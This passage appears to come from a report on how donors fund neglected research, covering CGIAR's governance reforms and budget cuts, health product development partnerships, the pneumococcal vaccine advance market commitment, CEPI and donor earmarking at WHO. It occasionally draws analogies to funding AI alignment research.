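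CGIAR's annual spending did rise after the Fund began, by 68 percent to $1.1 billion in 2014. Wadsworth thinks the Fund probably helped but admits that nobody can say what would have happened without it. The food price spikes of 2007 and 2008 had already made governments more interested in agriculture. Donors did not always leave Window 1 for selfish reasons. Britain moved much of its money to selected programmes in 2015 after an independent review of their performance. The World Bank, for decades the main source of untied money, cut its Window 1 contribution by 36 percent that year because its own budget was tight.

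Many of the governments that insisted on choosing their CGIAR projects also give to the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which severely limits earmarking. This suggests that donors could have accepted stricter rules at CGIAR. Wadsworth asks why they behave so differently toward the two organizations but does not answer the question.

### One CGIAR

In 2016 the donors and centres replaced the Fund's council and the centres' separate board with a new System Council, according to IISD (2016), a sustainable development institute. The council's seat rules modestly rewarded untied giving. Funders could hold up to 15 of the 20 voting seats, and the largest contributors had first claim on them. To rank contributors, CGIAR counted each Window 1 dollar three times, each Window 2 dollar twice, and each dollar for a chosen centre or project once. A donor needed a weighted $10 million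 a year to qualify. It could reach that by giving about $3.3 million to the whole network or $10 million to its own projects, so a rich donor could still qualify for a seat without giving up its projects.

A larger reform followed on 13 November 2019, when the council unanimously endorsed "One CGIAR" (CGIAR 2020). The centres would operate as one organisation, with shared management and more pooled money. The same people would hold a majority of votes on the central board and on the boards of the centres. This directly targeted the problem McCalla had described, the centres' power to refuse.

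Some of them refused again. In IPS's *'One CGIAR' with Two Tiers of Influence?* (2020), IPES-Food, a panel of food-system experts critical of industrial agriculture, wrote that big funders were behind the push, including the Gates Foundation, the World Bank and the American and British governments. They had promised a larger budget if the centres agreed and had allegedly threatened cuts for those that resisted. The forestry centre in Indonesia and the agroforestry centre in Kenya voted no. The panel gives no source for the threats, but offering money for integration fits what McCalla had recommended to donors, and a centre dependent on donors could easily take such an offer as a threat.

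In 2022 CGIAR's board asked an independent panel how the reform was affecting its partners, mainly in poorer countries. One of the panel's two conveners, Uma Lele, had managed the World Bank's critical evaluation twenty years before. The panel sent a survey to about 1,000 people and got almost 250 replies (CGIAR High-level Advisory Panel, 2023). Among respondents from inside CGIAR, 85 percent said they had been consulted on the reform, compared with 42 percent of current research partners and host governments and 30 percent of potential partners, a group that included farmers' organisations and national research leaders.

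Despite consultation, only 21 percent of insiders were satisfied or very satisfied with the influence that poorer countries had over priorities, compared with 47 percent of current partners and 15 percent of potential partners. Many respondents wrote that the new structure was top-heavy, or that CGIAR had asked for opinions and then ignored them. The panel grouped "somewhat satisfied" with "not satisfied", which makes respondents look less satisfied than they were. Only 12 percent of current partners and 24 percent of insiders chose "not satisfied" on this question, so the survey is better evidence of lukewarm support than of strong opposition. More than a third of potential partners said they did not know, and the donors' answers came from about ten people.

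By 2024 CGIAR was retreating from common boards. Its *Update on the implementation of the Integrated Governance Arrangements* (2024) recommended that central board members hold only two seats on each centre's board, rather than a majority. Donors were not pooling much more of their funding either. Fowler and Coffey's *Driving Strategic Investments in International Agricultural Research* puts the share that donors give to the network as a whole or to its established programmes at about a third, much as it was in 2010.

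### The American cuts and the 2026 budget

In 2025 the United States dismantled USAID, its foreign aid agency. USAID and the World Bank were the two founding donors whose long-term core money, by McCalla's account, had made CGIAR's system possible. In May, *Update on the Inception Phase for CGIAR's 2025—30 science and innovation Portfolio* (Milach, 2025) reported that cuts by one funder, which the paper does not name, would leave CGIAR $83 million short for the year. About $55 million of this was money earmarked for particular centres and projects. Programme funding from Windows 1 and 2 was expected to be 16 percent below budget, but some programmes faced much larger gaps because of how donors had distributed their earmarks. With untied money, CGIAR could have spread the loss more evenly.

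The cuts also hit some centres harder than others. CIMMYT, the wheat and maize centre that grew out of Rockefeller's programme in Mexico, lost roughly 40 percent of its budget, about $80 million, as USAID closed and other donors pulled back. Its leaders warned that it might not survive another year without new funding, according to the Pulitzer Center's *America's Retreat From Agricultural Science* (2026), which introduces reporting by the journalist Ted Alcorn. An estimated 60 percent of American wheat varieties descend partly from CIMMYT's breeding material, so the cuts may also hurt American farmers. China is interested in replacing some of the money, but its conditions could limit other countries' access to the centre's seed collection. CIMMYT could then survive but no longer provide the public good that donors created it to supply.

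CGIAR's financing plan for 2026 and 2027 (2025) shows how little money the network can now direct. The 2026 baseline for Windows 1 and 2, which includes some other central income, is $221.1 million. That is about 16 percent less than the $264.4 million CGIAR expected to spend in 2025. It is 36 percent less than the 2025 budget of $344.0 million, but that comparison overstates the cut because much of the budgeted money never arrived.

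Of the 2026 baseline, $104.1 million is unearmarked money for research across the whole network. That is roughly 10 percent of the network's 2024 budget of about $1 billion, which included the centres' own grants, though the total has probably fallen since. CGIAR's 2 percent levy on restricted money (Window 3 and direct grants) gives another estimate. The network expects to collect $9.7 million from the levy in 2026, which implies about $485 million of such funding. Adding the $201.7 million of new money expected in Windows 1 and 2 gives a total near $690 million, of which the unearmarked money is about 15 percent. If the levy doesn't cover some grants, the true share is lower.

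CGIAR reserves part of this untied money, first for the seed collections, which now have a guaranteed sum, and then for minimum amounts for training, digital work and gender equality. The rest goes to the main research programmes in proportion to the benefits that CGIAR projects for each by 2040. Protecting the seed collections fixes one of the failures that the World Bank's evaluators identified in 2003. For the other programmes, CGIAR no longer uses untied money chiefly to fill the gaps that donors leave.

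### The centres regain control

While its funding was shrinking, CGIAR reversed much of One CGIAR's design. Its new board, which took office on 15 June 2026, has the chairs of 12 centres' boards and six independent members (CGIAR, 2026). The centres' chairs therefore hold a majority on the central board, whereas One CGIAR was meant to give central board members a majority on the centres' boards. The new board also appoints its own independent members, a power the donors' council used to have.

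This should make it harder for centres to ignore central decisions, since their own chairs will have voted on them. It also creates a risk of capture by the centres, because most of the people overseeing the common programme lead organisations that it pays. CGIAR's leaders saw this risk, and the CGIAR (2026) paper proposing the board mentions a forthcoming policy on "conflicts of objectives". The paper leaves the division of duties between the board and the donors' council for later. CGIAR's *SC24 Chair's Summary* (2026) reports that the council expects the chairs to act in the interests of the whole partnership. It also reports that the council urged the forestry and agroforestry centres, which have joined forces as the Landscape Alliance, to take up their seat. Those centres voted against One CGIAR in 2020.

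The council agreed in June that setting priorities requires flexible funding and that Window 1 would remain central to it, but members can continue to restrict their gifts. The United States still had voting delegates at that meeting, although it had withdrawn funding on a large scale.

### Opposite complaints about the same donors

Fowler leads the Food Security Leadership Council, an American advocacy group, and Coffey runs Australia's Crawford Fund, which promotes agricultural research. Writing in June 2026 as lifelong supporters of the centres, they argue that CGIAR has drifted from raising farm productivity into work where it has achieved little. Its strategy has five "impact areas" covering 13 concepts, from climate adaptation to youth and social inclusion, and they see no basis in this for deciding what to fund. They also call CGIAR's governance top-heavy and expensive, and would replace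 its French headquarters with a small staff spread across the centres.

In 2020 IPES-Food made nearly the opposite complaint, that powerful donors had kept CGIAR too close to the Green Revolution, with its emphasis on better seed, and had neglected farming that relies on diverse crops and natural pest control. It cited an analysis it had done with the Swiss foundation Biovision, in which CGIAR's programmes met on average less than 20 percent of the indicators for research into such farming. It also objected that only 7 of the 22 members of the group managing the reform came from the global South.

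In 2002 CGIAR's committee of non-governmental organisations broke with the network over corporate influence. At least in later years, influence through funding seems to have come more from governments and foundations, since Wadsworth lists no company among the major donors for 2011 to 2015. Companies can still shape research in ways that a list of donors would not reveal, such as through patents or joint projects.

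Both sides in the argument over breeding have some evidence. Spending on productivity research fell steeply in the 1990s, as Fowler and Coffey's account would predict. IPES-Food's measure is weaker evidence, because the group chose the indicators and favours the kind of farming that scores well on them. Ecological farming research did not necessarily replace breeding, since the World Bank's evaluators found that much of the shift was toward local development and short-term donor projects. Studying how crops, animals and soil interact takes many years, as breeding does, so a series of three-year grants would probably serve both badly.

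The more basic disagreement is over who should set research priorities. Fowler and Coffey would leave this largely to the centres' scientific leaders. IPES-Food would give farmers, civil society groups and governments in the global South much more say. Donors can reply that they answer to taxpayers, who never agreed to fund whatever a committee of scientists preferred. Each position has some merit, but a donor that funds its own projects can act on its preference without persuading anyone else.

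Fowler and Coffey propose that each donor give at least 75 percent of its regular research contribution as general support, either to CGIAR or to a centre. That would restore part of the 1970s bargain, in which a government could choose to fund the rice centre but could not choose its experiments. It would not by itself ensure that neglected work was funded. If most donors gave their general support to favourite centres, that work would still depend on how much they gave to the common fund and whether CGIAR used that money to fill the gaps.

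## How did health partnerships get neglected drugs and vaccines developed?

Health partnerships got neglected drugs and vaccines developed by paying for work that drug companies had no commercial reason to do alone. Most of the money was push funding, in which a non-profit decided what product patients needed and then hired companies and universities to develop it. Donors also tried pull funding on a large scale, promising $1.5 billion to buy a vaccine. CGIAR could give breeding work to its own centres, but the health partnerships owned almost no laboratories and needed companies' compounds, factories and staff. Their position was therefore closer than CGIAR's to that of an AI body dealing with frontier labs.

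### Diseases that companies left alone

Sleeping sickness, which tsetse flies spread, kills almost everyone who goes untreated. In the late 1990s doctors still relied on melarsoprol, an arsenic-based drug that killed about one patient in 20. A safer drug had been available, but its manufacturer stopped making it in 1995 because it was unprofitable, as Anderson recounts in *Funders Float 'Natural Selection' For Non-Profit Neglected Disease Drug Developers* (2026).

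Patrice Trouiller and colleagues reported in 2002 that companies had brought 1,393 new chemical entities (drugs with an active ingredient never sold before) to market between 1975 and 1999. Only 16 were for tropical diseases or tuberculosis. *Development of and Access to Products for Neglected Diseases* describes this count as a call to action for the field. It also cites Trouiller's finding that the world spent less than $70 million in total in 1999 on drug research for malaria, tuberculosis, sleeping sickness and the parasitic disease leishmaniasis.

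According to *Disease foci of pharmaceutical research and development*, 37 of the 850 products that reached the market from 2000 to 2011, or about 4 percent, were for neglected diseases. Those diseases caused more than 10 percent of the healthy years people lost to illness and early death. Of the 37 products, 25 were new uses or new forms of existing drugs, eight were vaccines, and only four were new chemical entities. Four in twelve years is a slower rate than the earlier 16 in 25 years. Partnerships that started around 2000 could hardly have changed the later figure by 2011, because a new drug commonly takes more than a decade to develop.

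The gap has not closed since. *Rethinking pharmaceutical development*, from 2025, reports that since 2008 the American drug regulator, the FDA, has approved 13 new drugs for neglected tropical diseases, malaria and tuberculosis, and more than 1,000 for everything else. The figure of 13 somewhat understates the partnerships' work, because the developer of a drug for African patients may never apply to the FDA.

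The main obstacle was that nobody would pay to turn promising compounds into medicines. *New Drugs for Neglected Diseases*, a 2004 case for non-profit drug development, points out that scientists already knew an enormous amount about the parasites behind sleeping sickness and leishmaniasis, but most of that research stopped when they published it. Daniel Vasella, then chief executive of Novartis, agreed. *One step forward, one step sideways* quotes him telling the Financial Times that for-profit organisations could not do such work on a large scale and that it needed "a different system".

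### How a partnership runs its projects

Around the turn of the century, donors set up about a dozen product development partnerships, including Medicines for Malaria Venture (MMV), the TB Alliance and the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative (DNDi). Each is a non-profit whose staff manage a portfolio of projects that other organisations carry out.

A partnership begins by writing a target product profile, which describes the product it wants. A malaria profile might specify a tablet that small children can take and that cures in three days, survives tropical heat and costs less than a dollar. Companies working alone had often developed drugs that did not suit poor countries. Moran (2005), in *A Breakthrough in R&D for Neglected Diseases*, looked at 13 drugs that industry had developed without public partners and judged that only one was both useful and widely accessible in those countries.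 Some cost too much. Others had to be given intravenously, which is harder in a village clinic than in a Western hospital, or lacked the evidence doctors needed to give them to children.

The partnership then looks for compounds that might fit the profile and hires people to work on them. Moran found that two-thirds of partnerships' research spending since 2000 had gone to companies, split almost equally between large and small ones, and the rest to academics. Some projects had no committed company. For example, the TB Alliance took on PA-824, a tuberculosis compound that its owner, Chiron, did not want to develop fully, and paid contractors to do each piece of the work. The FDA approved the compound in 2019, under the name pretomanid, as part of a treatment for highly drug-resistant tuberculosis.

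At set stages, scientific advisers compare the results with the profile and recommend whether to continue. After laboratory and animal tests, a drug goes to Phase I, which tests safety in a small number of people, usually healthy volunteers. Phase II looks for signs that it works in patients, and Phase III tests it in a larger group, usually against the existing treatment. Costs tend to rise at each stage, so it matters a great deal how early the partnership drops a bad project. Here is a portfolio with invented numbers:

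| Stage | Projects entering | Cost per project | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | 100 | $3 million | $300 million |
| Phase I | 50 | $2 million | $100 million |
| Phase II | 30 | $8 million | $240 million |
| Phase III | 10 | $25 million | $250 million |

If six of the last ten projects succeed, the partnership has spent $890 million on six drugs, or about $148 million each. If it had carried all 100 projects through every stage, it would have spent $3.8 billion on the same six, or about $633 million each. A company has the same reason to stop projects early, but the partnership defines success differently and can keep a drug that patients need even if nobody would pay much for it.

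These decisions can go wrong. By the end of 2004, MMV had taken a synthetic relative of the malaria drug artemisinin from first exploration into Phase I for $11.5 million. Universities in Nebraska and Melbourne and the Swiss Tropical Institute did the early research, and the Indian company Ranbaxy manufactured the drug and helped develop it. In Phase II, patients had much less of the drug in their blood than healthy volunteers, and MMV withdrew in 2007. Ranbaxy continued without MMV and began selling the drug in India in 2012, combined with an older one. MMV may still have been right to spend its money elsewhere, but a rule that saves money on failures will sometimes drop a drug that another developer can bring to market.

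### From an abandoned compound to a pill

DNDi's first new drug for sleeping sickness took about 13 years to develop. By the mid-2000s doctors were replacing melarsoprol with safer treatments, but these required infusions in hospital, and most patients lived in remote parts of central Africa. DNDi wanted tablets that would work even after the parasite had reached the brain.

In 2005 DNDi began to search a family of several hundred compounds known to kill microbes. One was fexinidazole, which the German company Hoechst had worked on in the 1970s and early 1980s and then abandoned. Sanofi, the French company that had inherited Hoechst's drug business, agreed in 2009 to help develop and manufacture fexinidazole, and DNDi started testing it in people the same year. The main trial began in 2012 with 394 patients in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and the Central African Republic.

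After 18 months, fexinidazole tablets had worked in 91 percent of patients, compared with 98 percent for the hospital treatment. The investigators had decided in advance to accept a cure rate up to 13 percentage points lower, because far more people could get tablets than infusions. The European Medicines Agency gave a favourable opinion in November 2018, under a procedure for medicines intended for use outside Europe, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo approved the drug the following month.

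Some companies interviewed by Moran's team estimated that taking a new compound for a neglected disease from discovery to the start of clinical trials would cost around $50 million. Hoechst's earlier work probably saved DNDi part of that cost, but DNDi still had to pay for years of trials in central Africa.

DNDi and Sanofi then developed acoziborole, which cures the disease with a single dose of tablets. The Democratic Republic of the Congo registered it in June 2026. A patient who would have faced a course of arsenic injections in the 1990s can now take the whole treatment in one visit.

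### Why companies took part

Moran counted 63 drug projects for neglected diseases under way at the end of 2004. Partnerships ran 47 of them. Of the 63, eighteen were in clinical trials and two more were awaiting approval. At normal failure rates, Moran expected the 63 to produce eight or nine new drugs within five years, even if nobody started another project.

Governments had done little to bring this about. Private philanthropy paid for 80 percent of the partnerships' work, and large companies were involved in 32 of the projects without expecting to profit from the drugs. Companies told Moran's team that they wanted to protect their reputations from growing public anger, felt some ethical obligation, or hoped to build a presence in developing countries. The partnerships made this affordable because a company could do the early chemistry, which was relatively inexpensive and suited its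 skills, and leave the partnership to pay for trials in rural Africa. Smaller firms had commercial motives. A contract laboratory earned its fee, and a biotech company could learn about a compound it hoped to sell in rich countries.

Companies may have exaggerated their ethical motives in these interviews, but the explanation fits what they did, since no large new market for the drugs had appeared. Moran concluded from it that if big companies were already willing to work without profit, a government that used pull funding to guarantee them a large market might spend billions turning charitable work into commercial work.

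Moran's claims about cost need more caution. The partnerships spent $112 million on more than 40 projects from 2000 to 2004, whereas the usual estimate for one new commercial drug was $403 million in direct costs, or $802 million including the cost of tying up capital. But most of the partnerships' projects had not reached the expensive late trials. The $112 million also left out free work by companies and an older World Health Organization (WHO) programme that could not supply figures. Moran acknowledges much of this and still expects the partnerships to be cheaper. They probably were, but spending on unfinished projects doesn't show by how much.

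The same problem affects the evidence on quality. About half of the partnerships' projects aimed at drugs that worked in a new way, compared with 8 percent of the finished drugs from companies working alone. Ambitious projects fail more often, as Moran notes, so the partnerships' share of such drugs was bound to be lower among finished products. The later count of only four new chemical entities by 2011 suggests that the partnerships' early successes came mostly from improving existing drugs. Such improvements could matter just as much to patients. A children's version of the malaria drug Coartem, which Moran credits partly to WHO's programme, gave Africa its first safe and effective new malaria treatment in many years.

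### Who pays for the research

Since 2007 the G-FINDER survey has collected data on what funders and developers around the world spend on research into neglected diseases. The non-profit Impact Global Health runs it, and the Gates Foundation has paid for it from the start, according to Our World in Data's *Funding for technology* (2026). The organisations report their own spending, although the survey team follows up with the largest ones.

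Impact Global Health's *Smart Decisions* (2025) reports that the world spent $4.17 billion on these diseases in 2023, nearly $650 million less than at the 2018 peak, after adjusting for inflation. Governments supplied 63 percent, their lowest share on record, chiefly because of American cuts. Philanthropies gave $929 million, or 22 percent, and companies supplied most of the rest. The Gates Foundation alone gave 83 percent of the philanthropic money, about $770 million, which was nearly a fifth of the total.

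HIV, malaria and tuberculosis received 80 percent of the money that funders tied to a particular disease. Nobody reported spending anything on trachoma, an eye infection that causes blindness. This split might reflect the number of deaths, the quality of scientific opportunities or the funders' tastes, and people in global health disagree about which mattered most.

PATH's *Health R&D financing in Africa* (2026) reports that neglected-disease funding fell by nearly $97 million in 2024, its third annual fall in a row. PATH, a non-profit that develops health technology, warns of a "valley of death" because many products are reaching expensive clinical trials as funding shrinks. In the invented portfolio above, a partnership that could afford only five Phase III trials would have to drop five drugs regardless of their results. This would save only $125 million, after the partnership had already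 spent $640 million on the earlier stages.

Funding for the partnerships has fallen faster than funding for the field as a whole. Anderson reports that their funding for neglected diseases fell for five years in a row, to a record low in 2023. The Gates Foundation cut its grants to them by almost a quarter in 2024. Britain, their largest government donor, raised its contribution that year by 55 percent, from $40 million, but is now cutting its aid budget. DNDi reduced its research spending by 23 percent in 2025. At a summit in Berlin in October 2026, Veronika von Messling, a senior German research official, called the partnerships "an amazingly good deal", then told them that good performance would no longer guarantee their funding.

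This warning is partly justified. A partnership has strong reasons to end a failing project, because it can spend the money on a better one, but its staff have no similar reason to close the partnership itself if it is failing, so funders have to make that judgement. They can judge badly if they are looking mainly for savings, and a trial that stops halfway because of a budget cut produces much less for the money already spent.

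### A promise to buy a vaccine

The best-known form of pull funding in global health is the advance market commitment, which economists proposed for vaccines. Donors promise to subsidise purchases of a vaccine that meets a written standard, and the manufacturer agrees to keep the price low for years.

The commitment spares donors from guessing which projects will succeed, and it also addresses what economists call a hold-up problem. Suppose a company spends $300 million on a factory for a vaccine that only poor countries will buy. Once the factory is built, the buyers can push the price down to little more than the cost of making another dose, because the company would rather sell at that price than leave the factory idle. Expecting this, the company builds a small factory or none. In *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (2022), Kremer, Levin and Snyder model this bargaining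 and find that the best contract depends heavily on how close the product is to completion. Donors mainly need to encourage research when a product is far from ready, and to make sure that companies build enough capacity when it is almost ready.

In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. WHO estimated at the time that the bacterium killed more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. A suitable vaccine was already close to ready, since rich countries had one for the strains that circulated there and vaccines covering poor countries' strains had reached late-stage trials.

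Gavi, an international body that buys vaccines for poor countries, launched the scheme in 2009. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, set out its main terms. Companies competed for ten-year supply contracts with a price cap of $3.50 a dose. Gavi expected poor countries to need 200 million doses a year, so a company that promised X million doses a year earned this share of the fund:

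subsidy = $1.5 billion × X / 200

In 2010 GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year, which entitled each company to 15 percent of the fund, or $225 million. This subsidy added $3.50 to the price of each company's first 64 million doses or so, for a total of $7 a dose. They had to sell the remaining 236 million doses in the contract at no more than $3.50. If GSK sold all 300 million doses at the cap, it would earn $1.05 billion from ordinary sales and $225 million from the subsidy, an average of $4.25 a dose.

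The subsidy added 75 cents to the average dose, however much a company promised, so a company that promised twice as many doses earned twice as much from it. An ordinary subsidy of $3.50 a dose would not have had this effect. The $1.5 billion would cover about 429 million doses. A sole supplier making 30 million a year would collect it all in about 14 years, and one making 60 million would collect the same amount in seven. By tying the fund to promised capacity, Gavi gave companies a reason to build enough capacity to supply more children.

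### Was the money well spent?

By 2016 the vaccine had reached 60 of the 73 eligible countries, and companies were supplying more than 160 million doses a year. Kremer and colleagues estimate that it saved 700,000 lives. It was also cost-effective, at $83 for each healthy year of life gained.

These figures do not separate the effect of the commitment from that of the vaccine itself, because companies might have supplied poor countries anyway, only later or at another price. Kremer and colleagues say they lack a valid comparison. As a partial substitute, they look at the rotavirus vaccine, which prevents severe diarrhoea in children and which Gavi bought over a similar period without an advance commitment. Coverage in Gavi's countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine, and shortages were less severe. Had the pneumococcal vaccine spread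 only as fast as the rotavirus one, 67 million fewer infants would have received it, and more than 12 million additional years of healthy life would have been lost.

A comparison with only one other vaccine is weak evidence, since the two differed in more than their contracts. *Unjournal Evals*, a summary of outside evaluations of the paper, recommends further checks on how robust the estimates are. The three economists also helped to design the scheme. But the commitment could have been worthwhile even if it caused only part of the difference. If it caused all of it, the $1.5 billion bought years of healthy life for about $125 each. If it caused only a tenth, the price was about $1,250 each, which is still reasonable by the standards that WHO used, though no longer a bargain for the poorest countries. These rough figures leave out the ordinary cost of vaccinating the extra children.

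Critics argued that the donors had overpaid companies for a vaccine that was almost finished. Some activists pointed out that $3.50 was more than a dose cost to make. Kremer and colleagues reply that the relevant figure is the lowest price a company would accept. This could be higher than its manufacturing cost, because the company also has to pay for new capacity and may fear that richer customers will demand a discount once they see what poor countries pay. Offering less saves donors a small amount of money, but children die if the companies then refuse to supply the vaccine.

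Kremer and colleagues calculated that a price of $3.50 was better than $2 if the lower offer carried even a 4 percent risk of refusal. A rough calculation shows why this threshold is so low. At $83 for each healthy year, $1 million of vaccine buys about 12,000 healthy years. The lower price would save about $430,000. If donors could use the savings to buy healthy years elsewhere for $1,000 each, they would gain only about 430, or less than 4 percent of what they would risk. But if healthy years elsewhere cost $200 each, the lower offer would be worth making unless the risk of refusal exceeded about 23 percent. Kremer and colleagues accept that their figure is sensitive to the assumed cost of healthy years elsewhere.

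Later events partly support the critics. Both companies kept supplying the vaccine when the price fell to $2.90, and Kremer and colleagues conclude that at least one would probably have joined for less than $3.50. In 2019 a third manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India, qualified with a vaccine that it reportedly planned to sell for $2. The remaining $262 million may have helped attract it, although it had also received substantial push funding. But lower-income countries in the Americas were paying $12 or more, and the US government $137. Donors probably paid somewhat more than they had to, but paying too little for such a valuable vaccine would have been a much bigger mistake.

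The objection that the vaccine was almost finished is more serious for anyone who wants to steer research. The scheme is good evidence that a purchase commitment can expand manufacturing and speed up delivery, but much weaker evidence that one can lead to a new invention. Kremer and colleagues think that commitments for products further from market might do more good, but that donors avoid them for political reasons. Companies with a product close to market lobby harder than those with an early idea, and politicians prefer successes that arrive while they are in office.

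### Vaccines for epidemics that have not happened

An epidemic vaccine has an even weaker market than a malaria drug, because the disease may never appear. When Ebola struck West Africa in 2014, a promising vaccine had existed for about a decade, but nobody had paid to finish testing it. The outbreak killed more than 11,000 people. In 2017 governments and foundations launched the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) to pay for such work before an outbreak starts.

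CEPI started from a list that WHO had first drawn up in 2015. WHO's experts look for diseases that could cause an international emergency and that have few or no effective drugs or vaccines. Their 2018 list included Ebola, Lassa fever, Nipah virus, Zika and MERS, a deadly coronavirus, along with "Disease X", a placeholder for a disease not yet identified. WHO funds little vaccine development itself. For each disease on the list, CEPI asked whether money could plausibly produce a vaccine. It began with Lassa, Nipah and MERS, and later added chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease that WHO had ranked lower.

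In 2024, WHO's experts switched to assessing whole families of viruses and choosing a few representative members for research, so that scientists will have a head start on an unfamiliar virus from the same family. CEPI's strategy for 2027 to 2031 takes the same approach. According to GloPID-R's *CEPI Launch of CEPI 3.0*, the strategy covers the viruses and viral families most likely to cause outbreaks, as well as vaccine technologies that developers can adapt quickly to new ones. CEPI wants to be able to produce a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a threat.

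COVID-19 has been the main test of this approach so far. In 2018 CEPI had funded the University of Oxford to develop a MERS vaccine, which used a harmless virus to carry a gene from the MERS virus into the body. When a related coronavirus appeared in January 2020, the Oxford team put a gene from the new virus into the same carrier, and AstraZeneca later manufactured the vaccine for much of the world. In January 2020 CEPI also made grants to Moderna, whose vaccine succeeded, and to the University of Queensland, which abandoned its candidate because recipients could falsely test positive for HIV.

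CEPI deserves only part of the credit, even for its successes. Moderna's vaccine depended far more on American government money than on CEPI's, and Pfizer and BioNTech developed theirs without CEPI. CEPI's strongest claim to credit is that it funded coronavirus work before anyone had a commercial reason to, and could make grants within weeks of the outbreak.

CEPI was less successful at getting vaccines to poor countries. THISDAY's *CEPI Unveils Five-Year Strategy to Strengthen Global Pandemic Preparedness, Seeks $2.5bn Investment* (2026) reports that CEPI helped to lead COVAX, an international scheme that eventually delivered nearly two billion doses. COVAX had hoped to deliver that many by the end of 2021 but managed less than half, because rich countries had bought much of the early supply and India halted exports. Research grants gave CEPI little power over governments that wanted to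 vaccinate their own people first.

Most diseases on the list still have no vaccine. CEPI has supported more than 50 vaccine candidates, but the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Scorecard 2.0*, in its 2024 edition, found no new vaccine approvals for CEPI's original priority diseases. Seven candidates had entered Phase I and only one had moved into Phase III. Part of the problem is that researchers cannot easily show that a vaccine works when few people are catching the disease. In 2026, after outbreaks of hantavirus and of Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the better-known Ebola strain, CEPI's chief executive, Richard Hatchett, said that the gap between the threats and the world's readiness was still dangerously wide.

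CEPI needs $3.6 billion for its new strategy and had $1.1 billion when it announced the plan in February 2026. Part of the $1.1 billion was left over from earlier grants by the Gates Foundation and Wellcome, a British medical charity, according to Devex. The European Union has since promised €73.7 million for 2026 and 2027, which keeps its annual contribution unchanged. In March 2022, during the pandemic, CEPI asked for $3.5 billion but raised just over $1.5 billion, as Ravelo reported in *CEPI hopeful despite underwhelming replenishment* (2022). Donors seem to find it hard to pay for protection against future diseases, even soon after one has shut down their economies.

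### What the schemes depended on

All these schemes needed someone to describe the product before it existed. DNDi could ask for tablets that cured late-stage sleeping sickness and decide how much worse they could be than the hospital treatment. Gavi could write a contract for a fixed quantity of a vaccine that covered particular strains, at a fixed price. Without such descriptions, partnerships would have struggled to know which projects to drop, and donors could not have promised to pay for a result. It is much less clear whether anyone can describe alignment this precisely.

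They also relied on regulators who were independent of the partnerships and their donors. DNDi had an interest in fexinidazole succeeding, but the European Medicines Agency and the Congolese authorities decided whether the evidence was good enough. Regulators can also reverse their decisions. In 2023 the FDA approved a chikungunya vaccine that CEPI had helped to fund, then suspended its licence in 2025 after reports of serious side effects. Alignment research does not yet have a comparable authority to decide whether a method works.

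Finally, companies were willing to lend compounds and staff, largely because it cost them little. Sanofi gave up no profitable business by reviving fexinidazole, since nobody was going to make money from treating sleeping sickness. The manufacturers of the pneumococcal vaccine, by contrast, also sold it in rich countries and had high prices there to protect. They joined when donors offered a subsidy and a large guaranteed market. Frontier labs are more like those manufacturers, because they sell, or are preparing to sell, the models that safety researchers most need to study.

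## Who ended up setting the health research agenda?

Large donors set most of the health research agenda by choosing which diseases, technologies and organisations to pay for. The scientists and campaigners they funded also shaped it, as did drug companies, whose help the partnerships needed. All three groups can capture an international body, but in different ways. Donors tie their gifts to particular uses, recipients promote the work they are paid to do, and companies can refuse to take part until the terms change. In 2012 a WHO expert group proposed a treaty that would have reduced the donors' influence by making every government contribute, but governments rejected it.

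### Gifts that came with instructions

WHO gets part of its money from dues that every member must pay. Members decide how to spend these dues in an assembly where each country has one vote. Governments and foundations can also give extra money and choose what it pays for. *Trojan Multilateralism* (Sridhar and Woods, 2013) reports that WHO's two-year budget grew from $1.6 billion in 1998–99 to $4.2 billion in 2008–09, and the share that came as extra money rose from 49 to 77 percent. By these figures, the extra money quadrupled to about $3.3 billion, while the rest of the budget grew by only 14 percent, less than inflation.

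The two kinds of money went to different problems in 2008–09. The last column weights the other two by their size.

| Share spent on | Regular budget | Donors' extra money | WHO as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious diseases | 25% | 60% | 52% |
| Noncommunicable diseases, such as cancer | 8% | 4% | 5% |
| Injuries | 5% | 3% | 4% |

Sridhar and Woods write that WHO's regular budget roughly matched the burden of disease, but this overstates the match. WHO attributed about 60 percent of the world's deaths in 2004 to noncommunicable diseases. Donors seem to have strengthened a preference for infectious disease that WHO's members already had. Most of this money paid for health programmes rather than research, but a donor can earmark money for research in the same way.

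Aid officials call such gifts "multi-bi" aid. The money passes through a multilateral body, but one donor decides which theme or country it will fund, as in ordinary bilateral aid. If a government gives WHO $10 million to fight one disease in one country, the project carries WHO's name, although the other members never chose the project. Sridhar and Woods call this "Trojan multilateralism" and cite an estimate that it makes up about 30 percent of multilateral funding.

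They also describe how donors can choose more openly, by setting up a new fund with a narrow purpose. The Global Fund pays for work on AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, and Gavi pays for vaccines. The narrow purpose may explain why governments accept limits on earmarking at the Global Fund that they resisted at CGIAR. A government that gives to the Global Fund has already picked three diseases, whereas untied money for CGIAR could go to anything from forestry to fish.

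Donors had good reasons to like these funds. The Global Fund usually paid out within 9 to 11 months of a commitment, and its results were easier to check than WHO's. Donors also never gained full control of the older bodies. At WHO, the Director-General appoints the expert panels, the staff know more about the organization's work than any single government does, and the regional offices are largely independent. But the Global Fund, which covers three diseases, still relies on WHO to track outbreaks and set common rules, and few donors choose to pay for that work.

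### The largest private donor

The Gates Foundation had more influence over health research than most governments. *The Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation's grant-making programme for global health* (McCoy, Kembhavi and colleagues, 2009) classified 1,094 grants, worth $8.95 billion, that the foundation awarded from 1998 to 2007. In 2007 the foundation spent $1.22 billion on global health, compared with an annual WHO budget of about $1.65 billion.

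Research and development received $3.27 billion of the grants, and 70 percent of that went to vaccines and microbicides, which are gels and similar products meant to block HIV infection. This fitted Bill Gates's belief in new technology. McCoy and colleagues question the emphasis. They point out that child deaths from rotavirus can be treated as a reason for scientists to develop a vaccine, but also as a reason for governments to provide clean water. In the foundation's defence, they note that it spent 42 percent of the grant money on delivering health care and existing products, and that water and clinics are mainly a job for governments.

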